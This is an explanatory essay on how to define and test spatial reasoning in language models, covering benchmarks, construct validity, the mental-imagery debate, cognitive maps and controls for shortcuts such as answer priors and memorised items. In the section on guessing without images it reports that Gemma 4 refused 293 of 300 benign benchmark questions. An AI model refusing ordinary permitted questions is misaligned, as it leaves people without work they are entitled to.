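# How to define a testable criterion for spatial reasoning in language models, and keep it fixed

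## What people disagree about when they ask whether a model reasons spatially

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how they lie relative to one another, and what changes when an object or an observer moves. People use it to read a map, load a car boot or picture a room from its far side. Researchers have argued for years over whether language models have this ability. In autumn 2026, strong evidence appeared on both sides within about two months.

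OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mostly covers computer use, science and software engineering, but the demonstrations included 3D models of a circuit board and a car transmission. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) took such 3D models as a sign of a jump in spatial reasoning. On 6 September an independent researcher who posts as @spicylemonade reported that Astra had correctly answered all of his own spatial questions, which earlier language models had always failed. Later that day Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote on X that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had closed the gap. News reports such as Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026) brought both statements to a wider public.

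*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that people picked out the one altered view of a room 83.3% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the best model, a version of Astra. By the end of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was level with people on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments.

These results can all be accurate because they concern different things. One is about a researcher's private questions, another is about altered rooms, and the tie is about floor plans and a different company's model (Astra was still behind people there). Power's statement is harder to interpret because he spoke of spatial reasoning in general. The October results refute him if he meant that people no longer beat Astra on any spatial task, but he may well be right if he meant that models can now solve the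 familiar puzzles they used to fail. As Sina relays it, the post included no test, human score or threshold that would make clear which he meant.

It came without a criterion, meaning a written statement of which results would establish a claim, which would refute it and which would leave it undecided. The October tests supply part of a criterion, since they fix the questions and the scoring. But getting from "people do better on these questions" to "models cannot reason about space" requires a further premise about what the questions measure, and much of the argument is about that premise.

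### The models and the tasks

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A vision-language model also reads images. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of numerical codes and another component converts those codes into the same format as the words. The model can then process the image and question together.

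This difference affects how to interpret a wrong answer. A text-only model receives a description in which somebody has already named the objects and picked out the relevant relations. A vision-language model has to identify these itself, and it may overlook a chair before any reasoning begins. Liu and colleagues therefore separate spatial perception, which takes in and organises sensory input, from spatial reasoning, which manipulates an internal representation to predict something or solve a problem. The two are easy to confuse. @spicylemonade concluded from his perfect result that language models' trouble with vision is over, which is at least as much a claim about perception as about reasoning.

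Spatial tasks vary a great deal, but three short examples convey the flavour. In some, the model must infer a relation from other relations. The bakery is due north of the bank, and the bank is due west of the church. In which direction from the church does the bakery lie? (North-west.)

Other tasks ask what a scene looks like from somewhere else. You and a friend sit facing each other across a table, and you see a cup to the left of a plate. On which side of the plate does your friend see the cup? (The right.)

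Others again require the model to track a position through a series of moves. You face north, walk two steps, turn right, walk three steps, turn right again and walk two steps. Where are you now? (Three steps east of where you started, facing south.)

Any of these questions could be posed in text, and the table could also be shown in a photograph. They are far easier than the questions researchers now use to compare leading models, but they already show why a right answer is hard to interpret. Someone can solve the bakery puzzle by joining the words "north" and "west" without thinking about where anything is. Someone can answer the cup question by knowing only that left and right are swapped for a person sitting opposite. These are shortcuts, ways of getting the right answer without the reasoning the question's author meant to require. They tend to fail when the question changes a little.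 If the friend sits at the right-hand side of the table, the swapping rule gives the wrong answer, but anyone who pictures the table can see that the cup is now behind the plate.

### From a score to an ability

Researchers usually gather such questions into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. The ability they want to measure is called the construct. It is distinct from the score, just as a person's knowledge of French is distinct from their mark on a French exam. Construct validity is how well the score reflects the construct and not something else. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to infer things like intelligence or anxiety from tests because nobody can observe them directly.

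Shortcuts damage construct validity by raising a model's score above its ability, while other factors lower the score below it. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, which presents an 80-question benchmark from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, mentions models that write conceptually plausible code that doesn't fit how real-time 3D engines expect such operations to be done. A model that loses marks for this may have got the geometry right but the engine's conventions wrong. This is a real failure for a developer who needs a working 3D scene, but mostly noise for someone who wants to measure spatial reasoning.

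A researcher who used only the same benchmark's questions about relations and topology (what lies next to, inside or connected to what) could have concluded that spatial intelligence was solved. Even before Astra's release, nine of the sixteen models that Snap tested made no mistakes on those questions. Models did worse elsewhere in the benchmark, so Snap concluded that spatial intelligence was emerging but not yet solved.

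Scores also need to be compared with chance level, the average score from uniform random guessing, which is 25% when every question has four options. The best model in the altered-rooms test, which had four options per question, scored 39.7%. That is clearly better than guessing but less than half the human score, and a report could accurately cite either comparison. A model that consistently chooses plausible wrong options will score below chance.

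Karl Popper argued that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A claim that fits every outcome gives no information about what will happen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains a good recent example of a falsifiable claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which players explore unfamiliar interactive environments. Before launching it, ARC Prize hypothesised that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even a system that solved an environment might need substantially more actions than a person. Astra, running in software that preserves its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, then used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions.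 The hypothesis predicted the direction of a difference in something countable, so the result clearly contradicted it, and ARC Prize acknowledged this. ARC-AGI-3 covers more than spatial reasoning, but claims about spatial reasoning can be made falsifiable in the same way.

Someone who believes that "models have no real understanding of space" can dismiss each new success by saying that it was not real understanding. They may be right, but critics will attribute this answer to the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Someone who believes that "spatial reasoning is solved" can likewise blame every failure on an odd question or a poor prompt. Until both sides say what result would change their minds, more testing is unlikely to bring them closer to agreement.

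### Three claims that get confused

Even people who agree on all of these terms can mean different things by "does it reason spatially?" They may be asking whether a model solves spatial tasks, whether it solves them by spatial means, or whether it solves them as people do.

The claim that a model solves spatial tasks is only about performance. Tests can settle it fairly directly once someone has specified the tasks and how well the model must do them. Power and @spicylemonade were both talking about performance, which is all that matters for many purposes. Williams recounts that, the week after Astra's release, Thijs Simonian of OpenAI connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with impressive results after five iterations. Someone who only wants the painting needs the paint to land in the right place, however the model works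 out where that is.

To say that a model works by spatial means is to say, roughly, that it produces its answers using an internal record of where things are. This matters in practice for reliability on new questions. A record of the layout works for every seat at the table, not just the one where the left-right rule works. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, made a related point about Astra in general on the day of its release. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive, but said that the key question was how robust its abilities are, and regretted that scientists do not yet know much about how it works. A perfect score on a fixed set of questions does not show how robust a model's abilities are.

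A poor score doesn't show how the model reached its answer either. A model might hold an accurate layout and still answer incorrectly because it misread the picture or made a mistake in the final step.

One argument against spatial reasoning in language models, made by Liu and colleagues, is that models learn spatial words as statistical patterns. A model learns that "left of" tends to appear between "cube" and "circle" without truly grasping the relation. They attribute this to a mismatch between continuous physical space and discrete tokens. This is a fair description of what the training data look like to a text-only model, but it seems a weak argument about what the model ends up learning. Written directions through a town follow its geometry, and one way to predict them well is to keep track of the layout. The discreteness of tokens does not settle the question either, since a chess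 program stores the board in discrete symbols and few would deny that it represents where the pieces are.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PURESPACE*, tested vision-language models on rotating, projecting and completing abstract geometric objects. They found modest accuracy with no clear relationship to task difficulty, which suggested to them that the models lack genuine spatial understanding. But a graphics program that rotates a shape by calculating new coordinates works by spatial means if anything does, and it is as accurate at 170 degrees as at 10. A person who rotates a shape mentally should do worse as the rotation gets harder, so accuracy that doesn't vary with difficulty is mainly evidence against the idea that models reason as people do. It is at most a hint about whether they use spatial means, and a fairly weak one if the scores are low throughout, because a model that is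 close to guessing on easy items has little room to get worse on hard ones.

The claim that a model reasons as people do is more demanding than the other two, and it needs an account of how people reason. In the standard account, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, people reason about space with mental models, internal representations that preserve the geometry of a scene and that a person can rotate or inspect from another side in imagination. Place cells and grid cells in the brain support this by encoding location and distance. To show that a model works in a similar way, a researcher would have to find similarities in the process or its traces, for example that people and the model do badly on the same items and make the same mistakes. Equal scores are not enough, because different methods can produce the same score. The phrase "human-level" compares results, but many readers will take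 it to mean that the model reasons as people do.

People also differ in how they solve spatial problems. Someone solving the walking puzzle may notice that two steps north and two steps south cancel out, without ever imagining the walk. So a criterion that requires a model to reason "as people do" is incomplete unless it specifies which people and which task.

Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 supports some of the three claims much better than others. The model scored 99% with the software that preserves its earlier reasoning, so there is little doubt that it solves these puzzles. According to ARC Prize posts that Marcus reproduces, Astra wrote dense symbolic notes on each environment, and in one case recorded the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and the control that performed each operation. Orientations and lengths are spatial quantities, so if Astra worked from its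 notes, they are evidence that it used spatial means, at least in that environment. Most people would approach the same puzzle very differently, by looking at the screen and trying things.

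## Deciding what the word spatial commits you to

Plenty of people would say that a graphics program calculating new coordinates for a shape is only doing arithmetic. This is a disagreement about the word "spatial", and the same disagreement arises over language models, which can also turn a description into numbers and calculate.

Suppose a model is given a description of a room in which a lamp stands two metres east of a door and a sofa stands three metres north of the lamp. It is asked whether the sofa is to the left or right of someone standing in the doorway and facing the lamp. The model puts the door at (0, 0), the lamp at (2, 0) and the sofa at (2, 3), then calculates 2 × 3 − 0 × 2 = 6. A positive result means left and a negative one means right, so the model correctly answers "left". The formula works for any layout, but no step in it resembles standing in a doorway and looking.

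### Three definitions and the coordinate case

One option is to define spatial reasoning by task: a model reasons spatially if it solves problems about space. *OmniSpatial* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, gives a formal definition of this sort, under which a model has visual-spatial reasoning if it can learn to go from a series of images and a question to an answer that somebody can check in the real or a simulated world. The coordinate calculation clearly counts, and so would a memorised table of answers big enough to cover every question. Anyone who defines the ability by task has to choose the problems very carefully, because they are the whole definition. The left-right rule for a friend across the table counts against a model only if the problems include friends in other seats.

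It is hard to stick to a pure task definition. *OmniSpatial*'s definition excludes prior knowledge that does not come from the images, which is already a condition on how the model gets its answer. The benchmark doesn't fully enforce this condition. GPT-4 Turbo scored 34% without seeing the images, when guessing would have given about 25%.

A second option is to define spatial reasoning by method, and require a solution that transforms a representation that preserves the structure of the scene. Coordinates preserve distances, for example. The distance between (0, 0) and (2, 3) is about 3.6, and the door and the sofa are about 3.6 metres apart. Turning the whole room corresponds to a simple operation on the numbers. The coordinate calculation therefore counts, unless the definition also requires the solution to pass through the positions in between, as a turning object does. The memorised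 table and the left-right rule don't count, however many questions they get right. This definition requires some evidence about how the model reached its answers. It must also specify where the reasoning may happen, since a model could do the calculation in its reasoning trace (the step-by-step text it writes before answering), in a program it writes and runs, or in its internal activity.

The third option is to define spatial reasoning by inner representation, and require the model to hold something that works like a map. Unlike a single calculation, a map can be used to answer questions nobody had in mind when drawing it. For example, nine statements that each give the distance and direction between two objects can fix the relative positions of ten objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so a model with a map could relate the 36 pairs that no statement mentioned. If one object were then moved,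 the model's answers about all nine pairs that include it would change together.

The coordinate case is harder to classify. A model that keeps the coordinates in its internal activity and uses them for later questions has something like a map. A model that writes them in its reasoning trace is more like a person who sketches the room on paper, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that map is "inner". A model that works out two positions for one question and discards them has used a spatial method without keeping a map.

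If nobody has chosen a definition, a high score and a reasoning trace full of coordinates won't settle whether a model reasons spatially, because a sceptic can still say that it was only doing arithmetic. It also helps to choose before testing because the definitions need different evidence. Researchers who have collected only the answers of a model they can't look inside may be able to support a claim about tasks, but they can't later use those answers to support a claim about inner representation.

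### What psychology's dispute over mental images settled

Psychologists had a similar argument about people, which began with an experiment in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults each viewed 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the drawings showed the same object at orientations up to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants could not tell them apart by spotting a distinctive feature. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

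For identical objects, the average response time rose from about 1 second with no rotation to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The increase was nearly linear, at roughly 60 degrees per second. People made mistakes on only 3.2% of trials. They took no longer when the object had turned in depth than when the drawing had turned on the page, though a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. This suggests that they were comparing solid objects, not flat pictures. Participants said they imagined turning one object until it matched the other.

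According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the results raised difficulties for the view of the mind as a digital computer because they suggested that analog representations play an important part in thinking. Stephen Kosslyn became the best-known defender of the idea that mental images are like pictures. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1978, people took longer to shift their attention between places that were further apart on a map they had memorised. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that images are more like descriptions. People know that turning a real object further or crossing a longer distance takes more time, and they may reproduce those delays when asked to imagine doing it. The straight line would then come from what people know about the world and would reveal little about the format in which they store an image.

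Coordinates don't clearly belong to either side. The most concrete theory on the picture side, a computer simulation by Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz, stored an image as a set of points with locations in two dimensions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, called this format pictorial. Anyone who dismisses a language model's coordinates as "just numbers" should perhaps dismiss one of the main models of human imagery for the same reason.

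Anderson, a psychologist then at Yale, doubted that experiments of this kind could ever settle the format. A theory of images can't predict anything until it also specifies the processes that encode a stimulus S as a representation E(S), transform that representation (T), and turn the result into a response (D). The predicted response is D(T(E(S))).

Now suppose a rival theory uses a different format, and a rule f translates each representation in the first format into its own counterpart in the second, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates it back. The rival theory can represent the stimulus as f(E(S)). Its transformation step then applies f⁻¹, T and f in that order, and its response step applies f⁻¹ and then D. The resulting response is D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S). Each f⁻¹ f cancels, which leaves D T E(S), so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

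The argument has four premises. The first is that the only evidence is behaviour, meaning stimuli, responses and their timing. The second is that the rival format keeps every distinction the original makes, and the third is that a computer can translate between the two formats in both directions. The fourth is that theorists are free to choose the processes and their speeds. Without the fourth premise, the rival might give the same answers more slowly, because it has extra translating to do.

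Anderson used the example of a task in which people decide whether a rotated letter is normal or mirrored. In one model, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid a little at a time. In the other, it stores a list of lines and angles and gradually changes one number, the letter's orientation. Both models take longer for bigger rotations. Anderson thought that assuming the number changes gradually was no more arbitrary than assuming the picture turns gradually. A language model that reasons with coordinates could in the same way produce Shepard and Metzler's straight-line increase in response time with angle, so taking longer for larger angles would not show that a language model pictures anything.

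Hayes-Roth (1978) soon replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and denied that a description theory deserves equal credence just because it can account for results that support a picture theory. He also held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Pylyshyn also disagreed with Anderson, though both had criticised the picture theory. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded "relative complexity evidence", which is evidence about how much harder one problem is than another for the process in question, as the main way to choose between such theories. A theory that explains the pattern of difficulty has an advantage over one whose speeds are adjusted to fit it.

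Hayes-Roth seems right that a theory that predicted a straight line deserves more credence than one rebuilt afterwards to produce it. But the answers still don't reveal the format, and Anderson had already accepted that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice. He had also stressed that a theory can be wrong even if it is not unique. Behaviour can still refute a theory along with all its equivalents. For example, it can rule out a memorised table, which has no entry for a new layout and so lacks the distinctions that Anderson's proof requires. A test of answers alone can therefore support the claim that a model has a general method, but it can't show whether that method uses pictures, coordinates or sentences.

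Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data, though he thought researchers were unlikely to obtain them. Brain research later moved many psychologists towards the view that mental images are picture-like, at least in most people, and Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) subtitled their paper *The heterogeneity of mental representation* "Ending the imagery debate". The prospects for decisive data are better with language models than they were with people in 1978, because researchers with access to a model can record and alter everything that happens inside it.

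Results from language models have since helped to reopen the debate. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) used a task that psychologists had thought people could solve only with mental pictures. In one example, the solver imagines a capital D, rotates it 90 degrees to the left, attaches a capital J to the bottom, and names the resulting shape, an umbrella. They wrote 48 new puzzles, added 12 from a 1989 study, and had people rate from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted the intended shape. A hundred human participants averaged 2.85, compared with 3.35 for GPT-5 and 3.65 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both working from text alone. GPT-5 fell to 2.04 with minimal reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3 fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it generated a picture at each step.

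The models clearly pass under the task definition. McCarty and Morales think the models probably succeeded by manipulating language, and the drop in performance with less reasoning fits this. But the drop doesn't show which operations the models performed, and they may or may not have used anything like coordinates. The human results are also a problem for the picture view. One participant got the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental imagery, indicating no conscious imagery, but had the fifth-highest task score of the hundred participants. If people can do the task without pictures, it would be odd to require them of a model.

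### What counts as a map

The definition by inner representation goes back to 1948, when the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats learn a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and not just a chain of turns. In one of his experiments, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and opened new paths that fanned out in different directions. The path the rats chose most often pointed close to where the food had been. Rats that knew only the old turns would have had no reason to prefer it.

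The biologist Andrew Bennett reviewed this kind of evidence in a 1996 paper, *Do animals have cognitive maps?* Researchers had treated novel shortcuts (quicker routes that the animal had not used before) as the crucial sign of a map. Bennett argued that there was always a simpler explanation. The route might not have been new. The animal might have kept a running total of its own movements (path integration), which is enough to head straight back to a starting point. Or it might have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and walked towards it. Tolman's rats could have done this, because there was a lamp near the food. Bennett concluded that nobody had conclusively shown a map of Tolman's kind in any animal, and recommended that researchers stop using the term.

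He also found that they used it in two main senses. For Tolman and his successors, a map was a memory of landmarks good enough to let an animal take new routes. For the psychologist Randy Gallistel, it was any representation of space that an animal has. An ant that keeps track of the direction and distance to its nest has a map in Gallistel's sense but not in Tolman's.

The same ambiguity affects language models. In the walking puzzle (two steps north, three east, two south), a model can work out the final position relative to the start by keeping a running total, without knowing where anything else is. If that counts as a map, fairly simple systems have maps. Someone who follows Tolman will also want to see the model relate places that neither the question nor the route connected. If the criterion is that "the model has a map of the scene", it should specify which kind of map is meant and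 list the simpler explanations that the test has to exclude, which took Bennett's field decades.

### Dividing the ability into parts

Whichever definition someone chooses, they still have to say which spatial problems the claim covers. In *Scaling and Beyond*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) complained that the field lacked a precise definition of spatial reasoning for models that read images, and proposed two basic capabilities. Relational reasoning locates things relative to each other, and transformation reasoning works out what happens when things or viewpoints move. They argue that the pair is complete because it matches two established abilities in psychology, spatial relations and spatial visualisation. The boundary between the two is not entirely clear, because their description of relational reasoning includes perspective and their description of transformation reasoning includes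 changes of perspective. The question about the cup and the plate, for example, could go under either.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide spatial reasoning into three "primitives". Relational composition combines separate relations into one layout, as in the bakery puzzle. Transformation applies a rotation, a reflection or a change of viewpoint to a layout. State updating keeps track of a position through a series of moves. An and colleagues describe state updating as coordinate-based, and they looked for coordinates in the models' internal activity (and found some), so they evidently count coordinates as spatial.

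*OmniSpatial* divides spatial reasoning by the situations in which people use it, into four categories with 50 subcategories in total. Dynamic reasoning means predicting motion, complex spatial logic covers geometry and patterns, spatial interaction means acting within an environment such as traffic, and perspective-taking means adopting another viewpoint. This division is closer to what a robot or a driver needs, but it includes more that isn't spatial. Some questions come from driving tests and concern right of way, so a model could lose marks for not knowing the traffic rules.

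The choice of division can change the verdict on the same answers. An and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 200 English questions for each of three primitives. It got 49% right on relational composition, 28% on transformation and 62% on state updating, so it looks clearly weak at transformation. Zhang and colleagues' scheme would put rotations and movements together under transformation, and the average of 28% and 62% is 45%. The model would then look about equally good at both of that scheme's capabilities.

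Broad averages hide even more. OpenAI's o3, the best model when *OmniSpatial* came out, scored 56% overall. It scored 77% on questions about the viewer's own perspective and 30% on geometric reasoning, where guessing would have given about 25%. "Fairly good at spatial reasoning" describes neither result well. None of the three divisions is obviously the right one. Researchers can use any of them, but they need to pick one in advance and report the parts separately. Otherwise they can choose the grouping that gives the result they wanted.

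### Deriving the test from the claim

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that researchers should decide what a good score would mean before they choose a benchmark. Researchers often do the reverse. He worries that once a benchmark becomes the usual measure of an ability, developers build systems to do well on it, and the field gradually comes to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark measures. This goes further than the familiar complaint that people game their targets, because the field's idea of the ability changes too.

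His procedure has four steps and is easy to apply to the claim that a model holds a map of a described room. The first step is to state the claim as people use it. The second is to identify its theoretical assumptions, here that the model draws its answers from one shared layout rather than from separate facts about pairs of objects. The third is to work out what those assumptions require. If there is one layout, moving the sofa should change every relation that involves the sofa and no others. The fourth is to check whether the proposed test can distinguish systems that have the mechanism from those that don't. A test limited to pairs named in the description fails this step, because a model can pass by repeating what it read. Moving the sofa and asking about pairs the description never mentioned is a much better test.

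Kalaitzidis illustrates the procedure with a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues (2026) for AI systems that learn autonomously. The proposal appeals to theories in which learning depends on constant feedback from the environment. But its tests measure how many attempts or hours of exposure a system needs to reach human performance, and a system without such feedback could pass them.

This is a sensible demand, and following it would probably have prevented much confusion about spatial benchmarks. But the procedure assumes a claim about mechanism, as Kalaitzidis acknowledges, so it is of little use to someone who only claims that a model can draw accurate floor plans. The candidate tests it produces also still need checking in practice. His standard is very strict. A test fails if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism. If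 Anderson is right, no test of answers alone can meet this standard when the claim is about the format of a representation. Such a test can come much closer when the claim is that the model has some general method and not a memorised table.

Kalaitzidis says it would count against his view if ordinary benchmarks predicted how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests built his way, because tests of mechanism would then have no predictive advantage.

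### Whether the method has to be human

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, would object to a criterion that excluded coordinates merely because people don't use them. They call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from a human. They care instead about how general and flexible the model's procedure is. In their example, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, but a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table.

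They consider the objection that models should be judged against humans, because human thought is the only clear example of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. They also warn against including an ability's physical basis in its definition. If the definition of spatial reasoning required neurons, it would rule out every language model before any experiment was run.

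Liu and colleagues are closer to the opposite view. They say that language models lack an internal map of space that would let them model and adjust spatial relations as humans do, and they organise their survey around the gap between models and human-like reasoning. Kalaitzidis gives a better argument for caring about the mechanism. He says that equal outputs are not enough to support a claim that takes its meaning from a theory about how an ability works. The term "mental rotation", for example, comes from experiments in which people seemed to turn an object gradually. A program that computes the final coordinates directly doesn't do that, however accurate it is.

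The two positions are similar. Millière and Rathkopf also reject the memorised table, and Kalaitzidis wants to test whichever mechanism the claim names, whether or not it is human. For a claim about spatial reasoning in general, Millière and Rathkopf seem to have the better case, and coordinates should count. A claim that a model rotates objects mentally is narrower, and whoever makes it also has to defend the comparison with humans.

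Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. One example is a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and one group took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without running code.

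Arithmetic may play the same role in the coordinate case. Suppose the model places the door, the lamp and the sofa correctly but then multiplies incorrectly. Under a task definition, it has failed that question. If spatial reasoning means holding a map, the error is an outside factor, and a fair test might give the model a calculator. If it means a method that transforms spatial structure, and the multiplication is the transformation, the error is a failure of spatial reasoning, and a calculator would do part of what the test is meant to measure.

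## Building tests that shortcuts cannot pass

A test of whether a model has a general method for spatial problems needs questions that the model can't answer correctly with shortcuts. Suppose a model is given a description of a kitchen and has to locate the cup. It could work out the location from the description or guess "on the table" because cups are usually on tables. Both methods give the right answer for most kitchens, so the test can only distinguish them with descriptions that put the cup somewhere unusual.

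Four shortcuts recur in spatial tests. Researchers have developed controls for each, which are changes to the test that should make the shortcut fail while the intended reasoning still works.

| Shortcut | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pairings | The model puts the cup on the table because cups are usually there | Give the objects invented names, or put the cup somewhere unusual |
| Answer frequency | Most counting questions have the answer "2", so the model says "2" | Ask the questions without the images, then balance the answers |
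| Memorised items | The puzzle and its solution have been online for years | Generate new items |
| Cues in the wording | The model answers "left" because the question contains the word "left" | Change one relation so that the answer flips, or present the problem in another format or language |

Most controls catch more than one shortcut. Changing one relation, for example, also trips up a model that has memorised the original puzzle.

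### Familiar objects and invented names

Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) found in *SpatialText* that small language models relied on typical pairings. The models tended to treat a bed as facing north or standing against the main wall, regardless of the description. When a person lies on their back with their head to the north, their left hand points east, but the models often gave west, which is left on a map with north at the top.

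Adding pictures doesn't remove the problem. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites an experiment that used blank images to check what 14 vision-language models relied on. In every capable model, answers about left and right depended on the image, but answers about above and below came largely from prior expectations. This makes sense because lamps usually hang above tables, not below them, but can stand on either side.

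Invented names are a simple defence against shortcuts. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about rules with exceptions, uses them because a made-up word has no associations from training, so the model has to rely on the premises. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reduces familiarity in steps, with questions about two familiar objects, two coloured shapes, and two things called only "object A" and "object B". It also puts some of the familiar objects in unusual layouts. If a model does well when familiar objects are in their usual places and badly when they are not, it is probably relying on typical pairings.

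Renaming the relations is riskier than renaming the objects. *QSTRBench* (2026) replaced the names of spatial relations with seven-letter words generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*, but it also described each relation in English. *DecompSR* (2025) required models to work out a nonsense vocabulary without direct translations, using five examples, each given in both nonsense and English. On one-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 37%, and o4-mini's from 99% to 51%.

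This could mean that the models had solved the English versions by recognising familiar phrases. But a one-step problem requires hardly any spatial reasoning, so most of the difficulty was probably in learning the vocabulary. A person who is good at spatial reasoning might fail this test because they are bad at deciphering languages. A criterion can safely require invented names for objects, but if it also requires invented words for relations, it should define those words.

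### Guessing without the image

The easiest way to find out how much of a visual test a model can guess is to remove the images. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of the same place. Some questions name three objects and ask which of two the third is closer to. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 85.3% of these correctly with the photographs and 63.7% without them, while random guessing would give about 50%. The objects' names probably helped, since a pillow, for example, is usually closer to a bed than to a door.

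The counting questions allow another shortcut. A model can count the objects in each photograph and report the larger number, which is correct if both photographs show the same objects. But if each photograph shows three chairs and only two of them appear in both, there are four chairs in all. The shortcut gives three, and adding the two counts gives six. Suhas and colleagues therefore compared pairs that show exactly the same objects with pairs in which each photograph shows something the other doesn't. All twelve models they tested did much worse on the second kind. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 81.5% on the first kind and 50.0% on the second.

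With the photographs, Qwen's score fell from 70.0% on the first kind of question to 34.0% on the second. Without them, it fell from 37.5% to 7.0%, so the first kind was also much easier to guess. If Qwen solved a share k of the questions and guessed the rest at its success rate without images, g, its score would be k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives 52% for the first kind of question and 29% for the second. Combining two views still seems to be hard for Qwen, but correcting for guessing reduces the gap from 36 percentage points to 23.

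A low score without images doesn't always mean the answers are hard to guess. Google's Gemma 4 scored only 1.7% on the questions about which object was closer, because it refused to answer 293 of the 300. A test without images should therefore require an answer, or at least report refusals separately.

Such a test also shows only what a model can guess already. It misses patterns that the model could learn from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that designers look for these patterns before they release a benchmark. Their method has three steps:

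1. Split the benchmark's questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of the parts, without the images, and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the test, and compare the average score with the model's score before training.

The model never trains on a question it later has to answer, so any improvement must come from patterns that the questions share. Brown and colleagues applied the method to VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and objects such as dishwashers vary so little in size that the model could learn their typical sizes. In another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, while bookcases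 are the closer object in none of the 42 that involve them.

The same training made almost no difference on MMMU, a benchmark that depends heavily on factual knowledge. But GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably because it already knew the facts. Designers need to run both tests because a benchmark can pass one and fail the other.

Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates and videos of other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 points when it couldn't. Nearly all of the improvement could have come from learning what the answers tend to be, so the first figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking the model had learned to reason about space.

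Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess. The trained model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them. The gap, a rough measure of how much the videos help, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But the pruning changed what the benchmark covers, because it removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues sensibly released the pruned set as a separate benchmark. Rewriting the questions or balancing the answers would take more work, but would be less likely to change what the benchmark measures.

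### New questions and flipped answers

Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Developers optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and few researchers check whether a high score predicts anything outside the test. Published questions also end up in training data. In one study he cites, GPT-4 answered 65% of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones.

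The 39-point difference measures memorisation only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Another study that Fodor cites kept standard arithmetic problems and changed only the names and numbers, so its results are easier to interpret. Scores fell by 1 to 9 points, which suggests that models had partly memorised the originals but most of their success carried over to the altered versions.

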